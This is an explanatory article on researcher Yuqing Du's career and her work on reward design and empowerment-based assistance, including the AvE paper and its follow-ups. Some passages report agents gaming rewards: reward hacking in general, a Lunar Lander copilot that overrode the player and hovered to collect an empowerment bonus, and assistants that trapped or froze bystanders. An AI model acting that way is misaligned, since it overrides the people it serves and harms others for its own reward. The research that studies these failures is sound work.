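# Yuqing Du: her research and career from UC Berkeley to Google DeepMind

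## Who is Yuqing Du, and how did she come to Google DeepMind?

Yuqing Du is a machine-learning researcher and a Staff Research Scientist at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. On her home page, she describes her current work as multimodal generation and post-training, which is further training to make a trained model more useful or better liked. She says she works on Google's image generators Nano Banana and Imagen and its video generator Veo. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people want, mostly know her for "AvE: Assistance via Empowerment", a 2020 paper on which she was first author early in her doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley. The paper is about training a machine to help a person by increasing what that person can do, without guessing what the person wants.

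### Vancouver and Berkeley

Du earned a Bachelor of Applied Science in engineering physics, with a minor in honours mathematics, at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver. There she researched human-robot interaction at the CARIS Lab under professors Machiel Van der Loos and Elizabeth Croft. One of the lab's projects, for example, tested several robot cues in a laboratory experiment to find which communicates best, then studied that cue in a pedestrian space on campus. Three of the project's researchers, Nick Hetherington, Wesley Chan and Camilo Perez, also co-wrote the earliest paper Du lists, "Group Surfing", about a sidewalk robot that uses the pedestrians around it to navigate. She and her co-authors presented it at the International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA) in 2019. "Following Is All You Need" (2025), about robots that use people as planners in crowds,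 cites the paper.

In her Berkeley thesis, *Human-Centric Reward Design* (Fall 2023), Du traces her interest in machines that deal with people to the CARIS Lab. In the acknowledgments, she credits Pieter Abbeel with encouraging her to go into AI in the first place and thanks him for guiding her through "the past 4 years", which puts the start of her doctorate at about 2019.

Abbeel was Du's only adviser on record. He is the only one she names on her home page and the only one listed in the university's record for her thesis, *Human-Centric Reward Design*. The thesis lists him as committee chair and Anca Dragan, Alison Gopnik and Stuart Russell as members, and Du thanks those three as "the rest of my committee". Some people also call Dragan her adviser, an easy mistake because Dragan, a Berkeley professor who also directs AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, co-wrote "AvE" and a later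 paper, "Learning to Model the World with Language".

Two of the committee's members, Abbeel and Russell, appear on the *Our People* page of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which does alignment research at Berkeley. Abbeel became known for apprenticeship learning, in which a machine learns a skill from an expert's example, and used it to get helicopters to fly aerobatics. Gopnik, another member, is a psychologist who studies how children learn.

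### Rewards and the thesis

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system, usually called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes actions and receives a number, the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the agent to choose actions that lead to higher rewards. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers, so it defines what training will achieve. Reward design means choosing or learning a reward function that produces the behaviour people want.

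Teaching slides from UT Austin contain a small case in which reward design goes wrong. A machine can succeed at its task, stand idle or crash. The designer assigns 10 points to success, 0 to idling and −50 to a crash, which puts the three outcomes in the order any sensible owner would. Now suppose the only way to attempt the task succeeds nine times in ten and ends in a crash the tenth time. The expected reward for trying is

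0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4,

and 4 beats 0. RL will therefore push the machine towards the gamble, although its owner would rather it stood still. With these numbers, any crash risk below one in six is worth taking. A bigger penalty shifts that threshold without removing it: if the owner wants the machine to stand still whenever the risk exceeds one in ten thousand, a crash has to cost about 100,000 points. Few people would arrive at that figure by intuition.

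Du's thesis starts from this kind of problem. One alternative to rewards is imitation, where engineers train a model to reproduce demonstrations they have collected. This works where good examples are plentiful, as with internet text for language models. Elsewhere, she argues, demonstrations are expensive to collect, and a model trained on them can fail when it strays too far from the situations they cover. RL lets an agent learn from its own experience, but engineers still have to specify good behaviour through the reward function. In a game they can use the score as the reward, but complicated behaviour in the real world has no ready-made score. Du cites Daniel Dewey's Reward Engineering Principle from 2014, which states that reward design becomes harder and more important as agents become more capable. Even a small loophole can lead to reward hacking, where an agent earns a high reward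 through behaviour nobody intended.

Du argues that designers will need new ways to bring human input into rewards. She grants that using human input is an old idea, since researchers had already inferred reward functions from demonstrations and trained models to predict which of two behaviours a person would prefer. Her thesis divides human input into direct input, where people judge what an agent did, and indirect input, where the designer relies on general knowledge about people.

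The direct part is a single chapter, in which people label whether an attempt at a task succeeded and a pretrained vision-language model learns to make the same judgement. Such a model has already been trained on broad data, and it takes images or video with text and answers in text. The indirect part has three chapters. The first is "AvE", which is based on the premise that people like to have control over their surroundings. In the second, a language model suggests sensible things for an agent to try. The third compares children, adults and RL agents exploring the same Minecraft-like game.

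All four chapters began as separate papers, and the frame fits some better than others. "AvE" fits well because it turns a general fact about people into a term in the reward. In the language-model chapter, the human input is text that people wrote for other purposes, so the term applies only loosely. In the exploration chapter, Du and her co-authors measure how people explore so that someone can later design a better reward, but they don't introduce one themselves. Du posits, but does not test, the larger claim that more capable agents will *require* new forms of human input. The chapters are examples of what such input could look like.

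### Robots, internships and the present post

The thesis leaves out most of her robotics research, much of which concerns the "reality gap". A controller that works in a simulator often fails on a real robot because the simulator's friction, weights or lighting are slightly wrong. *Auto-Tuned Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) uses ordinary camera images of the real robot to correct the simulator. Estimating the true friction from video is hard, so the model instead predicts whether each setting is too high or too low, and the method adjusts the simulator in small steps. In ten trials of each method on a real arm, theirs consistently slid a cabinet open, while the usual approach of training across randomly varied simulators overshot the handle. Their method only occasionally got a peg on a rope into a hole, and they report that it has trouble when the initial settings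 are too far off. The paper was a finalist for a best-paper award at ICRA 2021.

At Everyday Robots, then Alphabet's robot company, Du, Ho and colleagues trained a robot to open latched office doors, as described in *Bayesian Imitation Learning for End-to-End Mobile Manipulation* (2022). They used 2,068 real demonstrations and about 500 simulated ones, and penalised the network for the amount of detail it kept from each image, which encourages it to encode real and simulated doors in the same way. The penalty for a given image also measures uncertainty, so the robot can rely more on whichever camera, colour or depth, has the lower penalty. The robot succeeded in 96% of trials in a real office, a gain of 16% over the baseline, and four of the ten test doors were new to it. The training also included a term from a companion paper led by Mohi Khansari (ICRA 2023), which pushes the network to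 treat an image and its simulated or realistic-looking translation alike.

In *It Takes Four to Tango*, Du, Abbeel and Grover (2022) turned to a different problem, choosing which goals an agent should practise and in what order. Their method also relies on reward design, but involves no people. It trains two learners, Alice and Bob, alongside two goal-setters. One goal-setter is rewarded with Alice's score minus Bob's on each goal, and the other with Bob's minus Alice's, so both do best by proposing goals that one learner can reach and the other cannot yet. If Bob forgets an old skill, the gap between their scores on that goal widens, and a goal-setter tends to propose it again. In simulated control tasks, learners trained this way handled unfamiliar goals better than those trained with rival methods.

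Du places three spells in industry within her doctorate. At Everyday Robots and DeepMind she worked on connecting generative models with robotics, and at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, on using RL to improve reasoning in language models. She dates none of them, and her papers give only outer limits:

- **Everyday Robots.** The door-opening paper appeared in February 2022 with a footnote saying she did the work while at the company, so the spell had begun by then and was probably over.
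- **DeepMind.** The likeliest product of her time there is the paper behind the thesis chapter on judging success, which came out in March 2023.
- **FAIR.** A first paper on reasoning reached a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2023. Du thanks its co-authors in the thesis that same autumn.

It is also hard to establish when she started her current job. Her home page doesn't say which month she joined or when she received the "Staff" title. "Imagen 3", published in August 2024, lists her as an author, so she was working on image generation at Google by then, within about a year of her thesis. The dates of the thesis and that paper suggest that she joined between late 2023 and August 2024.

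Bibliographies need some care here, because she shares her name with other researchers. dblp's *Yuqing Du* page, part of a standard index of computer science, mixes her papers with other people's work on wireless networks, edge learning and factory scheduling. ML Anthology's *Du, Yuqing* page is cleaner, though it counts one workshop paper three times. Her main collaborators fall into groups that follow the career closely:

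| Collaborators | Institution | Joint papers |
|---|---|---|
| Machiel Van der Loos, Elizabeth Croft | UBC | "Group Surfing" (2019) |
| Pieter Abbeel | UC Berkeley | Most of the Berkeley papers, from "AvE" (2020) to "Learning to Model the World with Language" (2024) |
| Olivia Watkins | UC Berkeley | "Auto-Tuned Sim-to-Real Transfer" (2021), "Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models" (2023), "DPOK" (2023), "Learning to Model the World with Language" (2024) |
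| Anca Dragan | UC Berkeley | "AvE" (2020), "Learning to Model the World with Language" (2024) |
| Alison Gopnik | UC Berkeley | "What Can AI Learn from Human Exploration?" (2023) |
| Daniel Ho, Mohi Khansari, Eric Jang | Everyday Robots, Google Research | "Bayesian Imitation Learning" (2022), "Practical Visual Deep Imitation Learning" (2023) |
| Ksenia Konyushkova, Serkan Cabi | DeepMind | "Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors" (2023) |
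| Roberta Raileanu, Sainbayar Sukhbaatar | FAIR | "A Study on Improving Reasoning in Language Models" (2023), "Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning" (2024) |

A search found no talks, interviews or podcasts in which Du speaks about AI safety, and her home page lists none. The closest she comes to a public statement is in her thesis, where she writes in the introduction that ensuring AI systems consistently behave in line with human objectives is an open problem, and one that becomes more pressing as those systems go into use. In the conclusion, she asks how designers could correct a learned reward when people's objectives change, and how anyone can be sure that AI feedback, which is cheaper than human feedback, agrees with what people would have said. She also writes that the human input should ideally represent everyone a system affects, directly or indirectly.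 These passages are about how to specify and check rewards, and she takes no position in them on how dangerous advanced AI might become.

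## Can a machine help someone without working out what they want?

Before "AvE", most work on machine assistance relied on goal inference, in which a machine estimates what a person wants from their actions and then helps them get it. The machine starts with a list of candidate goals and a probability for each. After each action, it raises the probability of the goals that would make that action likely and lowers the others. The formal version is the assistance game, in which a person and a machine share a reward function but only the person knows it. Abbeel and Dragan, two of Du's co-authors on "AvE", helped introduce that framework in 2016.

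*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways this can go wrong. People may not act as rationally as the calculation assumes, or the list of candidate goals may be poor. A missing goal is especially harmful because the probabilities of the listed goals always add up to one. Suppose a person is heading for C, but the list contains only A and B, equally likely at the start. The person takes a step that someone heading for A would take 30% of the time and someone heading for B 10% of the time. The machine now gives A a probability of 75%, and a few more such steps will bring that close to 100%, but nothing the person does can raise the probability of C.

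If a designer lists every possible goal, the machine has to start helping with very little evidence about which one is right, because a single step east fits every goal that lies to the east.

Guessing correctly what a person wants also doesn't determine how much the machine should do. Du and colleagues imagine a person trying to get down a hallway blocked by heavy objects. A robot could clear a path so that the person can make the trip themselves, or it could carry them to the far end.

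### Empowerment as a reward

Their alternative is to reward the assistant for increasing the person's empowerment, a measure in bits of how much someone's actions can determine their future state. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv had introduced the measure in 2005, and Polani is also an author of "AvE". For a person in state s, it is

E(s) = max I(A; S_T | s),

where A is a sequence of T actions, S_T is the state at the end of the sequence, and I is mutual information, the number of bits that knowing the actions tells you about the end state. The maximum runs over every way of choosing the actions, so the formula measures what the person could do from here, whatever they are actually trying to do.

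Mutual information is a difference between two uncertainties:

I(A; S_T | s) = H(S_T | s) − H(S_T | A, s).

The first term is the uncertainty about where the person will end up. The second is the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known, which is due to chance. Varied outcomes therefore add to empowerment only when the person controls them. If a coin toss decides which of two rooms someone ends up in, both terms equal 1 bit and the person's empowerment is zero.

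When actions have predictable results, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different end states a person can reach. A person who can reach only the cell they are standing in has log2(1) = 0 bits. If the assistant moves a block so that the person can reach eight cells, they have log2(8) = 3 bits. The assistant has done something useful without knowing which of the eight cells the person wants.

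The full reward is

R = R_original + c_emp × (human empowerment).

R_original covers what the designer wants regardless of the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions, and c_emp sets how much empowerment counts. The measure also discourages some pointless help. In one of the paper's examples, a robot controls four doors. One is too small for the person, and two others lead to the same place. Opening all four gives the person no more empowerment than opening two that the person can use to reach different places.

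### The gridworld test

Du and colleagues first compared the two approaches in a grid where a simulated person heads straight for a goal, but heavy blocks are in the way. The assistant can move the blocks and see the person, but it can't see the goal. To calculate empowerment, the researchers sampled 1,000 possible futures and took the logarithm of the number of distinct outcomes. Each outcome included the positions of both the person and the blocks. They ran 100 trials with random goals and counted a trial as a failure if the person had not reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

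These results are from trials where the person was boxed in, either by four blocks at the centre of the grid or by two in a corner. The step counts leave out failed trials.

| Assistant | Centre: success | Centre: mean steps | Corner: success | Corner: mean steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% | 2.57 | 100% | 4.35 |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 55% | 3.3 | 92% | 4.51 |
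| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 50% | 2.27 | 90% | 4.35 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 4.8 | 100% | 5.24 |
| Assistant told the goal | 100% | 1.91 | 100% | 4.1 |

Goal inference is the better method when its list of candidates is short and correct, because it then always succeeds and, at the centre, takes about half as many steps as empowerment. When the list is wrong or very long, its success rate at the centre falls to about half. The low step count in the row where every cell is a candidate is misleading because it averages only successful trials.

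The failures happen when an assistant that is wrong or unsure about the goal puts a block on top of it. The person walks up to the block and stops beside it, so the assistant gets no new evidence and never corrects its mistake. An empowerment assistant would tend to move that block, because doing so gives the person another cell to reach. Du and colleagues therefore suggest combining the methods, using goal inference when the goal is clear and empowerment when it isn't, though they did not build such a system.

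### A cheaper measure for real people

Sampling a thousand futures is practical in a small grid, but existing ways of calculating empowerment in continuous settings were too slow for an assistant that had to learn while a person used it. For their study with people, Du and colleagues used a rough substitute. The computer simulates a few random sequences of actions from the current state and calculates the variance of the end points, which is their average squared distance from the mean. A wider spread generally means that the person has more options.

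Variance can rank situations differently from empowerment, however, because it measures how spread out the outcomes are rather than how many can be told apart. Someone who can reach only two points, at −5 and +5, has a variance of 25 and 1 bit of empowerment. Someone who can reach eight cells, numbered 1 to 8, has a variance of only 5.25 but 3 bits of empowerment. An assistant trained on variance would favour the first situation, even though the second offers four times as many outcomes. Variance also counts random scatter as if the person had caused it. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy assumes noise is low and about the same everywhere, and they leave a proper study of its properties to later work.

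In the gridworld, the proxy succeeded nearly as often as the real measure, with 100% at the centre and 99% in the corner, but it was slower, taking 6.71 and 8.79 steps respectively. It too occasionally led the assistant to block the goal.

### Lunar Lander and the question of autonomy

The study with people tested shared autonomy, where a person and a machine control a device together. Participants played Lunar Lander, a simple video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Most people find the game very hard. The machine, called the copilot, received the player's commands and could replace any it rated much worse than the best available.

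Both copilots earned reward for landing at the right site, but neither could see where it was. They could see the player's last 20 commands, so each had some reason to learn to infer the destination from them. One copilot also received the empowerment bonus, calculated from ten random simulations of where the lander might end up. The study therefore tests whether empowerment improves a copilot that already has a landing reward, not whether it can replace that reward.

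The first tests used simulated players. When the player chose a wrong action 30% of the time, the empowerment copilot landed 30.7% of attempts, compared with 8.5% for the ordinary copilot. The empowerment bonus made almost no difference with a player that kept repeating its previous action (37.3% against 38.4%).

Twenty people then practised for 25 episodes and played 50 with each copilot, in an order that varied between participants. Nobody told them how the copilots differed. Each copilot had trained with a simulated player and kept learning as the participant played. Successful landings rose from 17% with the ordinary copilot to 33% with the empowerment copilot. A difference this large would be very unlikely if the bonus had no effect (p < 0.0001).

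Du and colleagues also say that their objective preserves the person's autonomy, but the survey supports this only weakly. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their control over the lander at 4.7 with the empowerment copilot and 3.6 with the other. Taken alone, that difference has a p-value of 0.025, but the survey compared the copilots on seven questions, which makes a chance result more likely. After a standard correction, the p-value is 0.175, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The difference in how often people felt the copilot overrode useful commands was not significant either. The only significant difference after correction was that people agreed more strongly that the empowerment copilot made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55, corrected p = 0.007).

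With only twenty participants, the study could have missed a real gain in how much control people felt they had. Their comments suggest that the copilot kept the lander steadier but left them less control over the side thrusters. Most of them could manage with the reduced control.

When the researchers set c_emp, the weight on the empowerment bonus, too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, sometimes preventing a landing altogether. This happened partly because the bonus depends on where the lander could go next, regardless of who is steering. A lander has many places to go while it hovers and almost none once it has landed, so a copilot can collect a large bonus for "human empowerment" while ignoring the human. The weight that worked best was 0.001, small enough for the landing reward to dominate.

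### Making it work in larger settings

Other researchers have developed the idea since 2020. Du co-wrote none of the later papers on assistance discussed here, but Dragan co-wrote the two that extend the method.

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) try to make empowerment usable in more complicated environments. They measure "effective empowerment", which is how much the person's current action helps predict later states, given how the person actually behaves. The original definition is based instead on the best the person could possibly do. To estimate effective empowerment, they train one network to predict future states from the person's action and another to predict them without it. The assistant earns more reward when knowing the action makes the prediction much better.

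They tested the new method on the AvE gridworld with 2, 5, 7 and 10 blocks. With two blocks, AvE reached the same final score as the new method and learned faster. With more blocks, AvE did worse than an assistant moving at random, and goal inference also failed on the harder versions. They also used Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game in which the assistant sees the kitchen as an image. In a cramped kitchen, the new method scored 91.33, a random assistant 69.26 and AvE 5.13. These results count against AvE's variance proxy more than against empowerment itself, since the new method is also a form of empowerment. All the people in these experiments were simulated.

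Myers and colleagues also asked when empowerment helps people get what they want. They proved that

√E ≤ (β/e) × J,

where E is effective empowerment, J is the person's average reward, β is how reliably the person picks better actions, and e is the constant 2.718. The result holds if the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states, every state is reachable, and the assistant looks far enough ahead.

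The inequality sets only a minimum for J, so J can fall even when E rises. If β/e equals 1, raising E from 0.25 to 0.36 raises the guaranteed reward from 0.5 to 0.6, but someone whose average reward was already 0.8 could still drop to 0.7. The guarantee is also an average over many possible goals, and a real person may care about a goal that rules out others. The paper gives the example of a couple who decide to have a child. They will have fewer choices of holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that discourages them for that reason.

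### Code that stops at the right place

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest code. Programmers often accept a long suggestion and then have to fix the part where the model guessed their intention wrongly. The paper's method, Empower, trains an assistant to write the predictable part and stop when the programmer has a real decision to make.

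A language model finds that point by reading an existing program and estimating how likely each next piece of text is. The training example ends just before the combined probability falls below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 80% and the next four pieces have probabilities of 99%, 95%, 90% and 60%. The first three have a combined probability of about 85%, and adding the fourth lowers it to about 51%, so the assistant learns to stop after three. This relates to empowerment because predictable text gives the programmer little influence over how the program turns out. If the assistant writes that text, the programmer's next keystroke is more likely to matter.

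In tests on 554 programming problems, another language model played the programmer. Ellis and colleagues report that Empower raised this simulated programmer's success rate by an average of 192% over an assistant trained on fixed-length completions. Their detailed results show a gain that large in only one of six pairings of assistant and simulated programmer, where success rose from 9.7% to 28.2%. In that pairing, the untrained model already solved 17%, so training on fixed-length completions had made it worse, and Empower's gain over the untrained model was 66%. Across all six pairings, Empower's average gain over the version trained on 20-token completions was about 107%, and it had the highest success rate in each.

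They also ran a blind study with 18 programmers, comparing Empower with an untrained model limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Most participants (78%) said they would rather use Empower (p = 0.015). Participants accepted 8.08% of Empower's suggestions, against 6.18% for the other assistant, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. Empower also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person against 333. The study measured preference and editing, and all the tasks were short, self-contained programming problems.

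### Other people in the room

All of these experiments involve one person and one assistant. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) added a bystander in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, which uses small simulated grids where an assistant moves boxes for a user. They say the assistant disempowers the bystander if it leaves the bystander with less empowerment than an assistant acting at random would have.

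In the first version, they blamed objectives such as empowerment that ignore people's goals. In an expanded version with a fourth author and a new title, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, they also tested goal inference, using 100 random layouts for each kind of assistant. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Goal inference |
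|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Goal inference therefore harms bystanders too, and far more often when the assistant can freeze them. Yang and colleagues suggest that a goal-inference assistant treats the bystander's movements as interference, while their empowerment calculation already assumes that the bystander will wander. The rates near 50% need some caution because the stated definition counts any loss, so an assistant with no consistent effect on the bystander could also fall below a random assistant in about half the layouts.

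In the recorded behaviour, one assistant that could push boxes but not pull them harmed a bystander by staying on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. Another left a bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them did nothing for the user.

An obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the empowerment of both people. The researchers tried this in 106 layouts where the ordinary empowerment assistant had disempowered the bystander. The change increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned less reward. This remedy also still requires someone to decide how much each person's empowerment should count.

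### Bringing goals back

Two theoretical papers from 2026 object to empowerment as a measure. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, point out that empowerment has no clear connection with achieving goals. They propose counting the goals a person could achieve, weighting each by how reliably the person could achieve it. Someone who can choose among k goals with certainty still scores log2(k) bits. With the setting they favour, a goal the person would reach only half the time counts a quarter as much as a certain one. They then combine many people's scores, giving extra weight to those with the least power.

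*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which maximising a person's empowerment leaves them unable to reach any of their goals. The person has four possible goals and three steps to act. One assistant blocks all four goals but lets the person play with seven switches. At each step the person can flip one switch or do nothing, which makes eight options, so three steps give an empowerment of 3 × log2(8) = 9 bits. Another assistant freezes the switches and makes every goal reachable. The person can then reach one of four goals at one of three moments, or none at all, which makes 13 possible histories and an empowerment of log2(13), or about 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment would therefore block the goals and offer the switches.

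A better estimate of empowerment would not fix this, because the example already uses the exact value. The problem was less likely to arise in Lunar Lander, because Du and colleagues measured only the lander's final position and so had already decided what mattered. In a house or an office, someone would have to decide which of thousands of things matter.

Heitzig and Potham's measure avoids the switches, but it needs a set of possible goals and a model of how people pursue them. The assistant doesn't have to guess which goal a person has, but its behavior still depends on which goals are in the set. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that an assistant rewarded in this way could exploit the choice of goals, and they don't recommend any of the measures they study as a safe objective on its own.

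Goal inference has also improved since 2020. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), an assistant helps someone build a structure in a Minecraft-like world without knowing the design in advance. It predicts the person's rewards and actions and plans under uncertainty. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) makes a related criticism, that copilots which correct individual commands without explicitly inferring a goal can improve a single movement but don't work out the task or plan its stages. It looks to large pretrained models, which already contain a good deal of knowledge about what people usually want.

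## How can people and pretrained models supply rewards for agents?

The assistant in "AvE" worked beside a person, but most of Du's 2023 papers study an agent that works alone and learns tasks for which nobody has written a reward function. To write one for a robot that tidies a living room, a programmer would have to list the right places for every object that might be there.

Researchers often fall back on intrinsic rewards, which an agent earns for exploring or gaining control rather than for completing a set task. Many of these reward novelty, giving the agent more in states it has seldom seen or can't yet predict. In *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) object that most novelty is useless. Television static and leaves moving on a tree never become predictable. An agent in a house can keep finding new arrangements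 of the furniture without doing anything its owner would want.

### Goals from a language model

In their method, ELLM (Exploring with Large Language Models), a language model suggests what a sensible player might try next, and the agent earns a reward for doing it. They first tested it in Crafter, a two-dimensional game like Minecraft in which the player gathers materials, builds tools and fights zombies. The original game has a "do" button that eats, drinks or attacks, depending on what the player is facing. The researchers replaced it with verb-noun combinations, which raised the number of possible actions from 17 to 260 and let the agent attempt nonsensical actions such as "drink furnace".

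One step of training goes like this:

1. A program describes the scene in words. The player sees water, grass, a cow and a diamond, is facing the grass, and is carrying a plant.
2. Codex, an OpenAI language model, receives this description with a list of valid verbs and the question "What do you do?" It might suggest drinking water, chopping grass, attacking the cow and placing the plant.
3. ELLM removes any goal the agent has already achieved in this episode.
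4. The agent acts, and a second program describes what it did, for example "chop grass".
5. A smaller language model turns that description and each remaining goal into a list of numbers, and ELLM calculates how similar they are. Identical phrases have a similarity of 1.

The reward is the highest similarity if it is above a threshold T, and zero otherwise:

r = max sim(description, goal) if this exceeds T, else 0.

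In this case "chop grass" matches a goal exactly, so the agent earns 1. If it chops grass again, that goal is no longer on the list. If the closest remaining goal has a similarity of 0.4 and T is 0.9, the agent earns nothing and has to try something else.

Agents trained with ELLM unlocked about six of Crafter's achievements per episode, while agents rewarded only for novelty unlocked fewer than three. The novelty method closest to ELLM rewarded any new combination of verb and noun, sensible or not, as long as the agent was facing the right object. Like ELLM, it gave no reward for repeats, but it had no language model to pick out the sensible combinations. An agent rewarded for achieving goals from a hand-written list of valid ones unlocked about nine. When the researchers let ELLM reward the same goal repeatedly, the agent settled on a few easy goals and stopped exploring.

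About 65% of Codex's suggestions were sensible and possible. The rest ignored the situation, made no sense or broke the game's rules. Impossible suggestions did little harm because the agent could never earn a reward for them. Silly suggestions that the agent could attempt, such as "mine grass", were a bigger problem and accounted for about a third of the rewards it earned. Codex also never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, which a player needs to mine stone. A missing goal like this can stop an agent from ever learning the skill.

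The prompt also helped Codex by including six of the ten sensible goals for which the agent earned rewards. These goals appear in two examples that the researchers wrote to show Codex the format, one of which uses the scene above. In a preliminary test with longer instructions and only one example, which contained two goals, the agent explored about as well, although the share of good suggestions fell to 34%.

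Exploring is only useful if it helps with a later task. In Crafter, continuing to train the same network on a new task worked badly, and agents often forgot how to move around. Du and colleagues had more success training a new agent and letting the old one choose half of the new agent's exploratory actions. ELLM was the only method with some success on all seven later tasks, though results varied a lot between runs.

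They also tried ELLM in Housekeep, a simulated house where a robot has to put misplaced objects where people would expect to find them. The language model answered yes or no for each pairing of an object and a place. It rejected at least 87% of the wrong pairings in every room, but accepted only 50% to 87.5% of the right ones. ELLM explored better than the other methods in three of the four rooms, with the largest gains in the two where the language model had accepted the most right pairings.

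ELLM depends on an accurate description of what the agent did, which the simulator normally provided. To test ELLM without the simulator's descriptions, the researchers trained a captioning model on 847 human descriptions and 900 synthetic ones. People had described chopping grass by its result, collecting a sapling, so the agent never earned the "chop grass" reward for chopping grass. When it chopped a tree, it often earned the reward for chopping grass as well. With these captions, ELLM unlocked fewer achievements but still explored fairly well.

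### How people explore without a score

ELLM's standard for sensible behaviour comes from text. *What can AI Learn from Human Exploration?*, a workshop paper by Du, Kosoy and colleagues from the same year, examined how people actually explore. The figures here come from a later, fuller version, *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025).

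The researchers recruited 51 children aged 6 to 12 at a museum and 24 adults at Berkeley to play Crafter for up to 20 minutes. Participants learned what the buttons did, but nobody told them the aim and the screen showed no score. The game seemed too hard for the youngest, so the analysis covers 26 children aged eight or over. Many participants already had some idea of what to do, since 77% of these children and 54% of the adults had played Minecraft.

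Lidayan and colleagues compared three measures that AI researchers use as intrinsic rewards:

- **Entropy** is higher when a player spends time in many different states, and spreads that time evenly.
- **Information gain** counts new experience, with less credit for each repeat. Trying an action N times in one state gives a total of log(1 + N), so the first attempt adds about 0.69 and the tenth about 0.10.
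- **Empowerment**, the measure from "AvE", here describes the player's own control over the game, estimated from what happened when they tried each action.

Players with higher entropy and empowerment tended to unlock more achievements, but information gain had no consistent link to achievements. The researchers suggest that a player can gain a lot of information by trying every action on every object, even though most of those actions do nothing. Entropy rose quickly at first and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. The researchers therefore propose rewarding variety (entropy) early in exploration and control (empowerment) later, but they did not train an agent this way.

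The correlations don't show that people were trying to increase their empowerment. They probably arise partly from how the researchers defined the measures. A game state includes what the player is carrying, and total empowerment is a sum over all states. Someone who makes more tools therefore reaches more states, which can raise both entropy and empowerment whatever the player intended.

Adults explored better than every agent trained on an intrinsic reward, and the agents needed more than 100 times as many steps as the adults to reach similar scores. One agent's reward was meant to increase entropy, but that agent ended with lower entropy than the other trained agents. A good objective can evidently fail if the reward approximates it poorly, as also happened with the variance proxy for empowerment in larger settings.

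The researchers also recorded what players said to themselves. Among ten children who talked enough to analyse, those who mentioned goals more often, such as needing meat or wanting to get a tree, unlocked more achievements (correlation 0.8, p = 0.005). That would fit with ELLM's use of goals stated in words, but the sample is tiny and the analysis was exploratory.

### Language that helps an agent predict

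Lin, Du and colleagues (2023) use language differently in *Learning to Model the World With Language*. They start from the problem that many useful sentences don't tell an agent what to do. If someone says "I put the bowls away", a robot cleaning up should move on, but a robot serving dinner should fetch the bowls. In both cases, the sentence helps the robot predict what it will find in the cupboard.

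Their agent, Dynalang, learns to predict future images, text and rewards, then practises on the futures it has predicted. The rewards still come from the environment. In a simulated house, hints about where things were or how to open a bin improved Dynalang's scores, while a method that mapped language directly to actions got worse as the hints became more varied. That comparison used only two runs of each method. Dynalang also learned to follow directions through scans of real homes, but did not match the best specialised systems. *World Models* (2026), a survey, credits it with the insight that an agent can learn language and prediction through a single objective.

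### Judging success from video

Dynalang's tasks came with a built-in reward, but with a real robot, someone has to judge whether it succeeded. Du worked on this problem during her internship at DeepMind. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (Du, Konyushkova and colleagues, 2023) turns the judgment into a yes-or-no question about a short video, such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?"

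People watched recordings and marked whether and when each task succeeded. The researchers cut the recordings into clips of about seven seconds, kept eight frames from each, and labelled a clip "yes" if it ended with the task complete. They then trained Flamingo, a DeepMind vision-language model, to predict these labels. They adjusted the parts that process images and left the language model unchanged, hoping to keep what it had learned from the web.

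They report balanced accuracy, which averages the model's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures. A model that always outputs "yes" gets 100% on successes and 0% on failures, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing.

The first test used a simulated playroom where people had made up the tasks in their own words. On new recordings of familiar tasks, Flamingo scored 83.4% and a detector designed for the playroom scored 80.6%. Human raters disagree often enough that a person would score only about 88%. On unfamiliar tasks, such as arranging objects in a square after training on arcs and triangles, the specialised detector fell to 49.9%. Flamingo scored 59.3%, which is better than guessing but far too inaccurate for a dependable reward.

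The second test used a real robot arm that inserted and removed gears of three sizes. The table gives the range of balanced accuracy across those sizes.

| Test conditions | Inserting: specialised | Inserting: Flamingo | Removing: specialised | Removing: Flamingo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 98.0–99.1% | 94.4–96.0% | 97.3–98.7% | 82.1–87.2% |
| Different camera | 50.9–78.0% | 89.7–91.0% | 53.8–85.8% | 75.9–79.4% |
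| Extra objects in view | 71.8–88.8% | 90.6–96.1% | 92.4–93.8% | 82.4–84.7% |

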